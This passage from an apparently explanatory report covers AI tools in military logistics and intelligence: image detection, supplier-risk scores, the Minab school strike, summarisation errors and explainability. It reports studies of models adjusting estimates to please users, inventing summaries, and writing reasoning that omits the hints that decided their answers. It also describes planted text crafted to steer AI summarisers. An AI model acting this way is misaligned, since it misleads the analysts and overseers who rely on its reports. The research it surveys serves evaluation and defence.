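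The network flagged about 9,300 squares at a 99% confidence threshold. A second program grouped neighbouring flags and ranked the resulting candidate locations, of which there were about 2,100. The region contained 16 real sites, so under 1% of the candidates were correct. Four people with no experience of satellite imagery then accepted or rejected each candidate on screen, which took them 42 minutes on average. Three students with about 700 hours of experience each searched the same region by eye, which took them about 57 hours, hence the figure of 81 times faster.

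The accuracy of both groups was about 90%, measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The famous result comes from comparing people who used a model with people who worked without one. None of the seven participants was a professional imagery analyst. The model saved only human time, because the computers needed about another 13 hours to process the images. The result is still impressive, because beginners did as well as experienced students in a tiny fraction of the time.

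The study also shows how a pipeline can lose a correct detection. The network identified one real site with 99.999% confidence, but it flagged no neighbouring squares, and the grouping program discarded isolated flags as noise. None of the reviewers, including two with long experience whom the researchers tested separately, had a chance to find that site. Marcum and colleagues could trace the mistake because they already knew where the sites were, which an intelligence section searching for something new would not.

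Three years later, several of the same researchers published a follow-up, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020). They calculated that a detector with 99% accuracy would still make 88,000 errors in 10,000 square kilometres of imagery. They worried about "error fatigue", in which analysts who keep rejecting false alarms lose faith in the tool. A newer network reduced the candidates from about 2,100 to 354 and still found all 16 sites. The team also trained separate detectors for launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles, since a real site should contain several of these close together. Combining the detectors removed more than 85% of the errors without losing a site.

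That idea should also work in supply. An unusually long wait is weak evidence on its own, and so is a cargo weight that doesn't match the manifest, but a ship with both is worth checking. The clues need to be independent, or the system will count one fact twice.

*Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes a search system closer to a logistics headquarters' needs, since its uses include continuous monitoring of chosen ports and airfields. Its models had recalls of over 90%, and it searched 119,000 square kilometres for fracking wells in two hours. All these systems are old by the standards of machine learning, and current ones would very likely do better on the same images. Searching for rare things would still be difficult, though, because a search for 16 sites among 19.7 million squares produces a long list of wrong answers unless the false-alarm rate is extremely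 low.

### Flagging risky suppliers

Buying agencies can use the same method to look for suppliers that might deliver counterfeit parts, go bankrupt or secretly belong to a hostile state. A supplier-risk model calculates a score for each company from the agency's records. The score might rise because of late deliveries, a price far below other suppliers' prices, a sudden change of owner, or an address shared with a company that the government has barred. Developers can set the weight of each factor by hand with expert advice, or train the model on past cases of fraud and failure.

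A model that scored each of the Defense Logistics Agency's 13 billion transactions and wrongly flagged one in a million would produce about 13,000 false alarms. Matching companies to their records is also difficult, because a dishonest owner can register a new company with a clean record and an honest firm may have the same name as a barred one. Past cases are a limited basis for training because they include only the cheats who were caught.

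A flag is therefore a good reason for a buyer to open the contract file but a poor reason to drop the supplier, because an honest firm can lose its business over a wrong flag. Flags are much more useful when they include their grounds, since a buyer can check a shared address in minutes but can do very little with only a score of 0.83.

### How training data mislead

Models learn from records, which depend on where people looked. Suppose a command receives 5,000 shipments by each of two routes, and 1% are compromised on both. Inspectors distrust the northern route, so they open 1,000 shipments there and only 100 from the south. They find ten compromised shipments in the north and one in the south. If the training data list every unopened shipment as clean, the northern route appears ten times as dangerous. Inspectors who follow the model's predictions will then search more in the north and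 find more compromised shipments there, and the next version of the model will be trained on those findings. Good results on a test set taken from the same records don't show that the model is accurate, because the test set has the same gap. The remedy is to open some shipments at random on both routes.

EMBERS, a system that began forecasting protests and other unrest in Latin America in 2012, had a version of this problem. It drew on news, blogs, tweets, exchange rates and food prices. According to *‘Beating the news’ with EMBERS*, it ran around the clock without a human in the loop, though its alerts were meant for analysts. Every month, evaluators compared its forecasts with a list of real protests compiled by human analysts from newspapers. This was a much more rigorous test than most, because the forecasts came before the events. But if newspapers ignored a protest in a remote port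 town, a correct forecast of it would count as a false alarm. A model trained on such a list learns to forecast the protests newspapers will cover, which only roughly match the protests that will happen.

EMBERS also used a word-sentiment list, which gives each word a fixed rating for qualities such as how pleasant it is. The ratings come from particular people at a particular time, and the people writing the posts may use the words differently. "Strike" usually means a work stoppage on a dock, but it may mean a missile attack in a war or good news on a sports page, and a fixed list gives all three the same score. Translating the list may also carry over ratings that speakers of the other language wouldn't give. An analyst who sees only the final "mood" of a town can't detect these problems.

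Newer models handle words better because they process each one along with the words around it, which probably fixes much of the trouble with "strike". University of Notre Dame's *Social media sentiment can predict when people move during crises* reports that, in a comparison of several methods on almost 2 million posts in three languages, pretrained language models gave the most effective early warning of people leaving their homes. But these models can't detect anything from people who never post, such as those who have no phone signal or are afraid to write. *Promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* recommends using forecasts mainly to aid policy analysis and identify unexpected conflicts, which seems about right for a supply headquarters too.

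### The state of Army supply records

Platz and Smith (2025), two officers from the same infantry division, found in *Army Sustainment Enterprise's Delayed Approach to Data Modernization* that only some supply data is easier to work with than tweets, even though armies produce the records themselves. The U.S. Army records maintenance and spare parts consistently, down to the individual vehicle, and units have used those records to forecast which equipment will be ready. But it had no central database with standard entries for fuel, water and ammunition, and two brigades might record their fuel quite differently. The Army runs more than 15 large training exercises a year and collects consumption figures at each, yet every arriving unit began its projections from scratch.

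Units were also emailing their supply status up to headquarters, so headquarters worked from figures one or two days old. That delay could change the conclusion in the tanker example, where the brigades reportedly have fuel for ten days and the longer route takes nine. If the fuel report is two days old, they have only eight days' worth left and will run out a day before the ship's fuel arrives. An AI system given the old figure would calculate a spare day of fuel instead of a one-day shortfall. Each figure in the table needs its own date, and the software should subtract the days that have passed since then.

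Platz and Smith wrote in January 2025 that the Army was about a decade behind commercial industry. The Army has since bought or built several new systems, including the one for tracking ammunition. New software can convert old records into a common format, but it can't recover what nobody wrote down. Wrong entries are also dangerous. Grajales describes a transport section that compared vehicles' missions with their repair records for 60 days. Using a simple statistical method, the section found that forklifts sent to motor pools often broke down the next day, but people had to go and find the cause. Somebody had been mislabelling loads, so the forklifts were lifting too much weight.

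### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two U.S. Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Bloomberg's investigation in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and American records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls and new entrances had separated it from the base by 2017. A 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings, according to Newser.

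An American analyst had noticed the changes and entered a remark about them in a digital tool in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an earlier Bloomberg report. The tool was not connected to the official database from which the military develops its targets. Other people reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. In CNN's similar account, relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, a separate surveillance tool picked up the changes, but the findings never reached the database.

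This was a simple failure to match two records about the same building. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on entries typed by hand. Its replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other systems in which analysts write remarks on imagery have had no connection to it. If both systems had used the same identification number for the building, the 2019 remark could have appeared whenever somebody opened the target's entry, without any need for advanced AI.

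AI's role in the disaster is much less certain. The main evidence comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who told Bloomberg that the site went into Maven with its old label and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected that. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

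In March, Semafor had blamed human error rather than AI. According to Newser's summary of that report, the school was on the list as a fixed military site, a kind of target in which current AI tools are less involved. These accounts are partly compatible, since people made the wrong entry and failed to correct it, and others may then have trusted Maven to catch it. Nobody has shown publicly that an AI system mistook the school for a base, or that the strike would not have happened without Maven. The officials also blamed a rushed schedule, with more than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours, and cuts that had reduced Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one.

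Official statements don't settle the question. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred a question about AI to Central Command, which declined to comment. In September, a United Nations mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. The Pentagon's report could contain more about Maven, but in October officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

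Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some. Some targeting experts also hope for automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing the results. These checks would be useful even if most of their flags were wrong. If a check wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, staff would spend about 25 hours reviewing the 50 extra cases at half an hour each, which is very little time compared with the benefit of finding one school.

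## Summarising reports with language models

After software has translated and ranked the 600 items, a language model condenses them into half a page for the commander. If the items average 300 words, the model must reduce 180,000 words to about 300. The summary is useful only if it keeps the right points and doesn't change their meaning.

### How the software builds a summary

The software usually starts by splitting the reports into passages. If it cuts them at a fixed length, the warning "the following is unconfirmed" may end one passage while the claim it refers to begins the next. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) note in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* that splitting by content gives more coherent passages than splitting at a fixed length.

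The software then looks for the passages that best match the question. A separate model turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A common way to compare two lists, a and b, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top part multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom part corrects for how large the numbers in each list are. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The first roughly measures talk of danger, and the second talk of maintenance. The question "Is there a threat to the fuel pier?" is (3, 1), the dock worker's post about divers is (2, 1), and the port's inspection notice is (1, 3).

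- Dock worker's post: (3×2 + 1×1) ÷ (√10 × √5) ≈ 0.99
- Inspection notice: (3×1 + 1×3) ÷ (√10 × √10) = 0.60

If the software only passes on passages that score above 0.7, the model receives the report about the divers but not the notice that may explain their presence. The best evidence against a threat often doesn't mention threats, so a search for threats can easily miss it. A second search for planned work at the pier would probably find the notice.

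The model then writes the summary from the selected passages and an instruction, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model's training still affects every word, so the summary can include details that appear in no report. If there is too much material for one pass, the software may summarise it in batches and then summarise those summaries, so any hedge lost in the first round will also be missing from the final text.

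Finally, the software attaches citations. The model may produce them along with its sentences, or another program may look for a matching passage afterwards. Either way, the cited passage can be real and still not support the sentence.

Many current models could take all 600 items at once, without searching. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, found some support for doing this. They gave ten models questions about invented people and events, along with documents that supported either the right answer or a wrong one. When the models had to search, putting a document with the wrong answer first in the results made nine of them 8 to 66 percentage points more likely to adopt that answer. When the models received all the evidence at once, its order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. However, the searching models could make only three searches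 or document openings, and the documents were typically under 20 words long, which made the test much easier than handling 180,000 words of reports.

Some of what analysts know does not reach the model. An analyst who reads the local language may remember that a particular dock worker posts alarming rumours every month. Another may have heard in a phone call that an ally's informant has been wrong before. CSET points out that data about war are scarce, and that traditional intelligence methods can be more valuable where they draw on a richer understanding of the context. Analysts can type such knowledge into the system as a note unless source-protection rules forbid it, in which case someone who knows the source has to correct the summary by hand.

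### Seven ways a summary can mislead

| Error | At the fuel port | Where it usually enters |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The summary describes the divers' equipment, which no item mentions | Writing |
| Omission | The inspection notice is missing | Search, or cutting to length |
| Dropped hedge | "May be considering" an attack becomes "is planning" one | Extraction or writing |
| Merged sources | The dock worker's divers and the ally's armed group become "divers from an armed group" | Writing |
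| Double counting | One allied report and its three repeats become "four sources" | Search, if it returns the repeats as separate evidence |
| Stale report | The fuel figure from two days ago appears as today's | Splitting, if the date stays behind in another passage |
| Planted text | An opponent's false post makes the pier seem dangerous | Collection, before the model receives anything |

A reader may catch a crude fabrication by searching the sources for the words. A sentence that wrongly merges two reports is harder to catch, because a real report supports each half. Liu and colleagues also list shifted quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order as errors that checking software still struggles to detect. People can find errors of time difficult too. In *LongNovel* (2026), a test of how well software detects fabrications in summaries of novels, two researchers labelled the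 errors by hand. They agreed perfectly on false numbers and invented events, and least on errors of time, though agreement there was still high (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

Planted text, unlike the other errors, is deliberate. Some of it is ordinary false reporting that could also fool a human reader. An opponent can also tailor text to the software, so that it ranks high in a search or resembles an instruction to the model. The model may follow such an instruction because it receives its real instructions and its sources as one stream of text.

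*Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) describes training a program to rewrite search results so that an AI summariser would cite them. The program worked against three small OpenAI models but failed against a fourth, GPT-5 mini, which relied heavily on the web address when choosing sources. Relying on the address gives some protection against clever wording, but not against a false report on a trusted site. A headquarters can limit the damage by labelling outside text as untrusted and by allowing the summarising model only to write.

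### Scoring the fuel-port summary

Suppose the summary for the commander makes 12 factual claims. An analyst checks each one against the items and finds support for 10. The analysts also read through the pile and list eight points that matter to the decision. The summary includes six of them.

- Faithfulness, the share of claims with support: 10 ÷ 12 ≈ 83%
- Coverage, the share of important points included: 6 ÷ 8 = 75%

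A summary with fairly good scores like these could still skew the decision about the tanker. Suppose the two unsupported claims are that an armed group is planning to attack the nearest port and that four sources agree on this, and the two missing points are the inspection notice and the age of the fuel figures. All four mistakes favour turning the tanker away. Three make the port look more dangerous, and the fourth hides the risk that the brigades will run out of fuel before the ship arrives by the longer route. Another summary with the same scores might only have got the harbour master's name wrong and left out the weather.

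Deleting the two unsupported claims would raise faithfulness to 100% but leave coverage at 75%. A summary consisting of one true sentence would also be 100% faithful. Buyers of summarising tools should therefore ask for both figures.

Small error rates also compound across the claims in a summary, as they do across the steps of a pipeline. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, all the claims in a 12-claim summary will be right only about 54% of the time.

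### Counting one informant twice

We can calculate how much damage the phrase "four sources" does. Suppose that before any of these reports came in, the analysts put the chance of a real threat to the port at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a report like the ally's is three times as likely to appear if the threat is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the report triples the odds.

| Evidence counted | Odds of a threat | Probability |
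|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The informant, once | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| The same informant, counted twice | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| The allied report and its three repeats, counted as four | 81 to 9 | 90% |

The correct risk in each of the last three rows is 25%, because the repeats add no evidence. A commander who would accept a 25% risk to keep the brigades supplied might refuse a 90% risk. Few commanders calculate this on paper, but most people will be more worried by four sources than by one.

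Sources can also be partly independent. If a second informant heard the rumour in the same café but also saw one of the men, the second informant's report might multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 3. The odds would then be 4.5 to 9, or 33%. Somebody has to judge how much the second report adds, and the reports may not contain the information needed to do so.

Asking the model to list only what several reports confirm can make the summary worse. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) tested five models on sets of two to ten documents. When they asked only for information that the documents shared, the proportion of wrong content rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. Current models are surely better at finding shared information than those from 2024. But even a perfect list would include the allied report, because four documents contain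 it. A better instruction is to trace each claim to its first source and group the repeats under that source, with an analyst confirming any group that could change the decision.

### Measured error rates

The closest public test to an intelligence summary is probably RAGTIME, which the American standards agency NIST hosted in 2025. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Research teams built systems that searched about four million news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, then wrote cited reports in English. The shorter reports were limited to 2,000 characters, roughly the length of the commander's half page. NIST's assessors read relevant stories, wrote an average of 16 questions per topic that a good report should answer, and checked the reports against them.

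In the system with the best citations, the cited documents fully supported 64% of sentences. At that rate, about eight sentences in a 12-sentence report would have full support, which is worse than the invented fuel-port summary. The system with the best coverage included only about 23% of the expected points.

The scoring was strict. Every document cited for a sentence had to support the whole sentence, so a true sentence that drew half its content from each of two stories failed. A point counted towards coverage only if its citation was sound. Because of a mistake in assigning the work, people judged only about two thirds of the sentence-citation pairs, and GPT-5 Mini judged the rest. The results are still worrying for anyone who would trust a cited report without opening the sources, though newer systems would probably score higher.

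Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of five leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The material included novels, news, science, recorded talks and European law. Three people rated each set of summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness on scales from 1 to 5. Summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were slightly more coherent than the human ones but, on average, a little less faithful.

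Those gaps are fairly small, and the human writers did not have to summarise 600 items in 24 hours. Without a language model, most items in the tanker example would get no summary. The comparison with human writers matters more for the dozen items that an analyst has time to summarise by hand.

Older results were much worse. In the study by Belem and colleagues, up to 45% of the content of news summaries and up to 75% of the content of conversation summaries was wrong, counting points that were off topic or too vague as well as those that were invented. Drivers' debriefs are conversations, so any new tool would be worth testing separately on them.

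### Findings that become too broad

Some summaries apply a finding more widely than the source did, even though they contain no invented facts. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted three changes: dropping a quantity, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation.

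A language model summarising a debrief of five drivers could drop the numbers, change the past tense to the present, and turn an observation into a recommendation. "Two of five drivers saw men near the bridge on Tuesday" might become "Drivers see men near the bridge", and then "Convoys should avoid the bridge". The change of tense is often harmless in a science summary, but in intelligence it makes an old observation look current.

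When summarising, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B made conclusions broader in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instruction. Claude models did best, at no more than 20%. In a comparison with expert summaries of medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries. Asking for accuracy didn't help and may have made things worse. On medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o's rate was 45% with a simple request and 60% when told to avoid inaccuracies. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Chat websites often don't let users change this setting, so a headquarters may need its technical staff to do it.

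Words such as "likely" cause a related problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a test in which 19 models put numbers on 11 expressions of probability. The models mostly ranked the expressions as people do, with some differences between models and prompts. But a model that interprets "likely" correctly may still misuse it in its own answers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) gives mean probabilities for the phrases that GPT-4o used on a set of science questions: 0.71 for "I think", 0.36 for "very likely" and zero for "likely". This is nearly the reverse of what a reader would expect. Such extreme figures may come from phrases that appeared only a few times, and GPT-4o is an old model. Even so, a summary should quote the source's own word and leave new estimates of probability to the analysts.

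### How the question changes the answer

A staff officer might ask, "We think the group will attack the pier. Can you check?" Including the guess can affect which evidence the model finds, even though the request seems reasonable. Xiao and Yu added a similarly worded wrong guess to their questions, with the user admitting to being unsure. Accuracy fell by 42 and 44 percentage points in two versions of GPT-5.6, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable effect.

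The GPT models made most of their errors when searching. They retrieved evidence against the guess much less often, partly because a query that contains a name tends to return documents that also contain it. In the same way, a search for "attack on pier" at the fuel port would find the rumours and could miss the inspection notice.

Telling the models to look for evidence against their leading answer raised accuracy by 30 points in GLM-5 and 23 in Qwen3-Next, but lowered it by 11 in MiniMax M2.5, even though that model opened more of the opposing documents. A unit should test such an instruction on its own model before making it standard.

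The wording of a prompt can also change what a model concludes from the same evidence. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave 14 models simulated data in which hospital prices rose after a merger. Some prompts asked the model to determine the effect, while others began "I want to show" and named the result the user wanted. The data were identical, but Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 reported much smaller rises when the user wanted to show that there were none. The models that were most accurate with neutral wording often changed their estimates the most. This was a statistical task, so the size of the effect may differ for summaries, but it's still a good reason not to choose a model on accuracy alone.

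Asking a model for advice carries a similar danger. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) gave four leading models business data that showed a correlation but did not prove causation. The models pointed out this weakness in 92% to 100% of answers when asked to examine the data academically, but in only 7% to 18% when asked what management should do.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the academic prompt explicitly mentioned causal relationships. The differences among the practical prompts are more informative. When asked for a recommendation or for help justifying one, the models showed the necessary caution in only one of 200 answers. When asked how to judge the matter, three of the four models were cautious every time. After a follow-up line asking the model to reconsider the causal relationships, 73% to 100% of answers were cautious. An AI model scored the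 answers, though Okumura checked 50 by hand and agreed with 90% of its scores.

For the tanker, this means asking "What do the reports show about activity at the pier, and what could explain it?" before anyone asks what the ship should do. Allen and Peterson suggest putting the question in neutral, supportive and opposed forms. A headquarters could run all three in minutes. If the answers disagree about the divers, the analysts should go back to the original items rather than pick the version they like best. Agreement is only mildly reassuring, since a notice missing from the input would be missing from all three answers.

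### Choosing how to produce the summary

A unit can choose between extractive summaries, which copy sentences from the reports, and rewritten ones. Copying keeps hedges such as "may be considering" intact, but the summary reads less smoothly and can still mislead if it copies the post about the divers without the notice. The best evidence for copying comes from RAGTIME, where the organisers' own extractive system came first among the multilingual systems on the combined human score for support and coverage. However, its lead was small and only 55% of its sentences had full support, so copying does not guarantee a well-supported summary. If the original is in another language, the copied sentences are translations, which somebody has to check.

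Citations for every claim are useful in either kind of summary, because the analyst doesn't have to search 600 items for the source of one sentence. Lawrie and colleagues conclude that accurate citation is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks. That seems too optimistic, since their best system reached 64% under human scoring. Citations also don't reveal omissions, because a notice missing from the summary has no sentence there to carry a citation.

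A fixed template can help reduce omissions. It might require the date, the original source, any doubts the source expressed, in the source's own words, and possible innocent explanations for each reported threat. Direct evidence for templates is limited. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that structural constraints made answers more faithful without any retraining, which is encouraging but is only weak evidence about intelligence forms.

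Templates also carry a risk, because a model may fill an empty field with information that isn't in the reports. Belem and colleagues asked models to summarise topics that the documents never discussed, and told them to reply that they had found nothing. GPT-4o still wrote a summary up to 44% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 79%. A unit can test a newer model for this by giving it reports that contain no threat and counting how often it describes one.

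For facts that come up repeatedly, such as the depth of the harbour, the template can draw on text that people have already approved. In *Lighthouse*, Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a civil rights archive and found that a chatbot that returned expert-approved answers scored higher than small language models that generated their own. The test was easy for the approved answers because the experts had prepared for the questions. The same team kept its older transcripts of archive papers because newer AI transcripts, though fluent, were less reliable on names. They preferred losing text to inventing it, which is the right preference for the names of ports and ships.

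The last option is to have a second model check the first. In RAGTIME, GPT-5 Mini judged whether documents supported sentences, and it scored about 0.81 for both precision and recall against human judgements. At that level it would miss roughly one unsupported claim in five. If the fuel-port summary contains two such claims, the checker would have about a two-in-three chance of catching both, assuming its mistakes are independent. Another automatic judge in the same project, based on an older Llama model, accepted far too many sentences. It rated 93% of sentences as supported for the system that people scored at 64%.

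Checkers can also remove good material. Belem and colleagues tried five simple ways of cleaning up finished summaries, which cut wrong content by up to 7 percentage points but also removed up to 6 points of relevant content. A second model is therefore more useful for marking doubtful sentences than for deleting them. It should come from a different developer if possible, since two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

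The tanker summary needs a mix of these methods. A rewritten summary is enough for the weather, berths and general background. For the divers, the inspection and the allied report, the half-page summary should quote the originals, with dates, in a translation the analyst has checked, and list the three repeats under the report they came from. A second model can check every sentence against its citation while the analysts search the original items for anything that would explain the divers.

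## Finding out why a system gave its answer

The commander reads in the half-page summary that divers may be preparing to attack the fuel pier, and asks the analysts why the system reached that conclusion. They may be unable to find out. Such opacity has at least four causes, and fixing one does little about the others.

### Four causes of opacity

Some models are too complicated for anyone to follow. A language model calculates each fragment of a word from billions of numbers, and no single number stands for "divers" or "threat", so publishing the numbers wouldn't help the analysts. The analysts need a simpler model or, if none can do the job, good evidence from tests.

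Vendors also keep models secret to protect their profits. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be quite easy to understand if its owner published it. A contract that lets the buyer's staff inspect the formula would remedy this. Some people defend secrecy because it stops others from gaming a score. Rudin answers that a score people can game was probably badly designed, but that seems too optimistic about hostile suppliers, who could rent a new office once they learned that a shared address counted against them. The buyer's staff can still inspect the formula without showing it to suppliers.

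Security classification can hide the reason for an answer even when the model is simple. The summary might draw on an intercepted call that only two people at the headquarters are allowed to know about. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) tells staff to find another way to gain sufficient understanding when security rules out full visibility. At the fuel port, someone with the right clearance could examine the call and tell the commander how strong the evidence is without revealing the source.

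Finally, the analyst may lack the training to recognise a system's blind spots, even if its programmer knows them. Blanchard and Taddeo cite a proposal by Vogel and colleagues that analysts learn to make good use of a system's output, recognise the limits of its data and methods, and find other sources to cover its blind spots. Finding another source can be as simple as asking the ally which port its report referred to. Vogel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Analysis*, argues that agencies need to consider such human factors before they design or deploy a tool.

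### What an analyst needs an explanation for

An analyst may need to defend a judgement to a commander who doesn't like it. Blanchard and Taddeo cite a Deloitte report's argument that analysts who trust their tools can "stand behind their assessments even when powerful people may disagree". For the tanker, the commander mainly needs to hear the evidence for and against an attack and how the analyst weighed it; the calculations inside the model matter much less.

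To find an error, the analyst needs to know what the system responded to. Rudin describes a medical neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on some X-ray images, a label that identified the equipment and not the illness. A model that flags risky shipments could make a similar mistake by responding to a form that inspectors fill in only when they are already suspicious.

An overseer who has to assign responsibility needs to know whether a bad result came from the data, the model or the person using it. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, and staff make typing errors when they enter them. If they get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Unless the overseer can see how COMPAS combines the factors, it's very hard to tell whether a typing error changed the score.

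### Models that people can read

An interpretable model is one whose own calculation a person can follow. Rudin gives an example with three rules. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or have more than three earlier offences at any age. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

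An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, can handle more complicated patterns. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes how it calculates a contribution for each factor and adds them up. An invented score for a supplier might look like this:

- Starting value: −4.0
- Price 40% below other suppliers' prices: +1.2
- New owner in the past year: +0.8
- Address shared with a barred company: +2.5
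- Total: 0.5

The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total)) turns the total into a probability, in this case 62%. Suppose the buyer looks up the address and finds an office block with 300 tenants. Removing the 2.5 points lowers the total to −2.0 and the probability to about 12%. This correction is rough, but a buyer given only the 62% figure couldn't have made it.

Interpretable models can still be wrong, and one with 500 factors is too large for people to read in practice. They can also take more work to build. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep the model small took significantly longer to train.

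### Explanations added afterwards

If a model is too complicated to read, a second program can try to explain it. One common method fits a simple model to the complicated one's answers. Another estimates how much each factor contributed to a result.

Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. At that rate, about 54 of the 543 flagged shipments in the earlier example would come with a wrong explanation.

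An explanation can also predict the model's answers correctly but give the wrong reasons. Suppose an opaque model flags shipments with late paperwork, and most late paperwork comes from the northern route. A second program, built to explain the flags, might attribute them to the route if it has route data but no paperwork dates. Inspectors would then search the wrong crates. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it accused COMPAS of using race, because age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, could have produced the same pattern.

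These explanations may be hard to use even when they are right. *LLM-Grounded Explainable AI for Supply Chain Risk Early Warning* (2026) notes that scores for individual factors often need an expert to interpret them. Its method uses a language model to turn the scores into written risk reports, which are easier to read but give staff a second model to check. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), which the Pentagon helped fund, reports that hardly any researchers in the field test whether their explanations work for people.

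Even so, an approximate explanation is often better than none for finding errors. Rudin concedes that such an explanation would have exposed the X-ray mistake. A buyer can use an approximate explanation as a hint about what to check, but shouldn't cite it as the reason for dropping a supplier.

### Citations

A citation can show that a source supports a claim, but not why the model made the claim. For example, the summary might correctly cite the dock worker's post for the sentence about the divers, but the model may have put that sentence first because the staff officer's question mentioned an attack.

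Analysts defending a judgement hardly need to know why the system gave its answer, because the commander wants to know about the pier and can read the post. The reason matters a lot if the analysts suspect that the system exaggerates threats. The UK Ministry of Defence advises staff to identify alternative sources and their origins whenever an AI system advises an operator, so that they understand how much the system may be influencing the decision.

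### A language model's stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Experiments show that this text can leave out a factor that decided the answer, even though it reads like a record of how the model reached it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer in the hint. Young used another model to judge the written reasoning, and it classified 69.7% of these cases as acknowledging the hint's influence. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Young built on, had found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

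The model acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in its reasoning 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that it had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time. Unfortunately, the last two hints most resemble what happens in ordinary staff work. An officer may mention what the colonel thinks, or continue a conversation in which the model has already called the pier unsafe.

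A rougher count based on keywords found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For the model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A headquarters should therefore check whether its software saves the reasoning or only the answer.

The exact rates are uncertain. A different scoring method raised Young's overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%, and DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the hint much more often than in the earlier experiment, probably in part because the new hints were more explicit. But no model in either experiment always disclosed the hint.

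Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, looked at individual steps of reasoning. They stopped a model after each step, had it finish the problem 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change in that rate:

importance = chance of the answer after the step − chance before it

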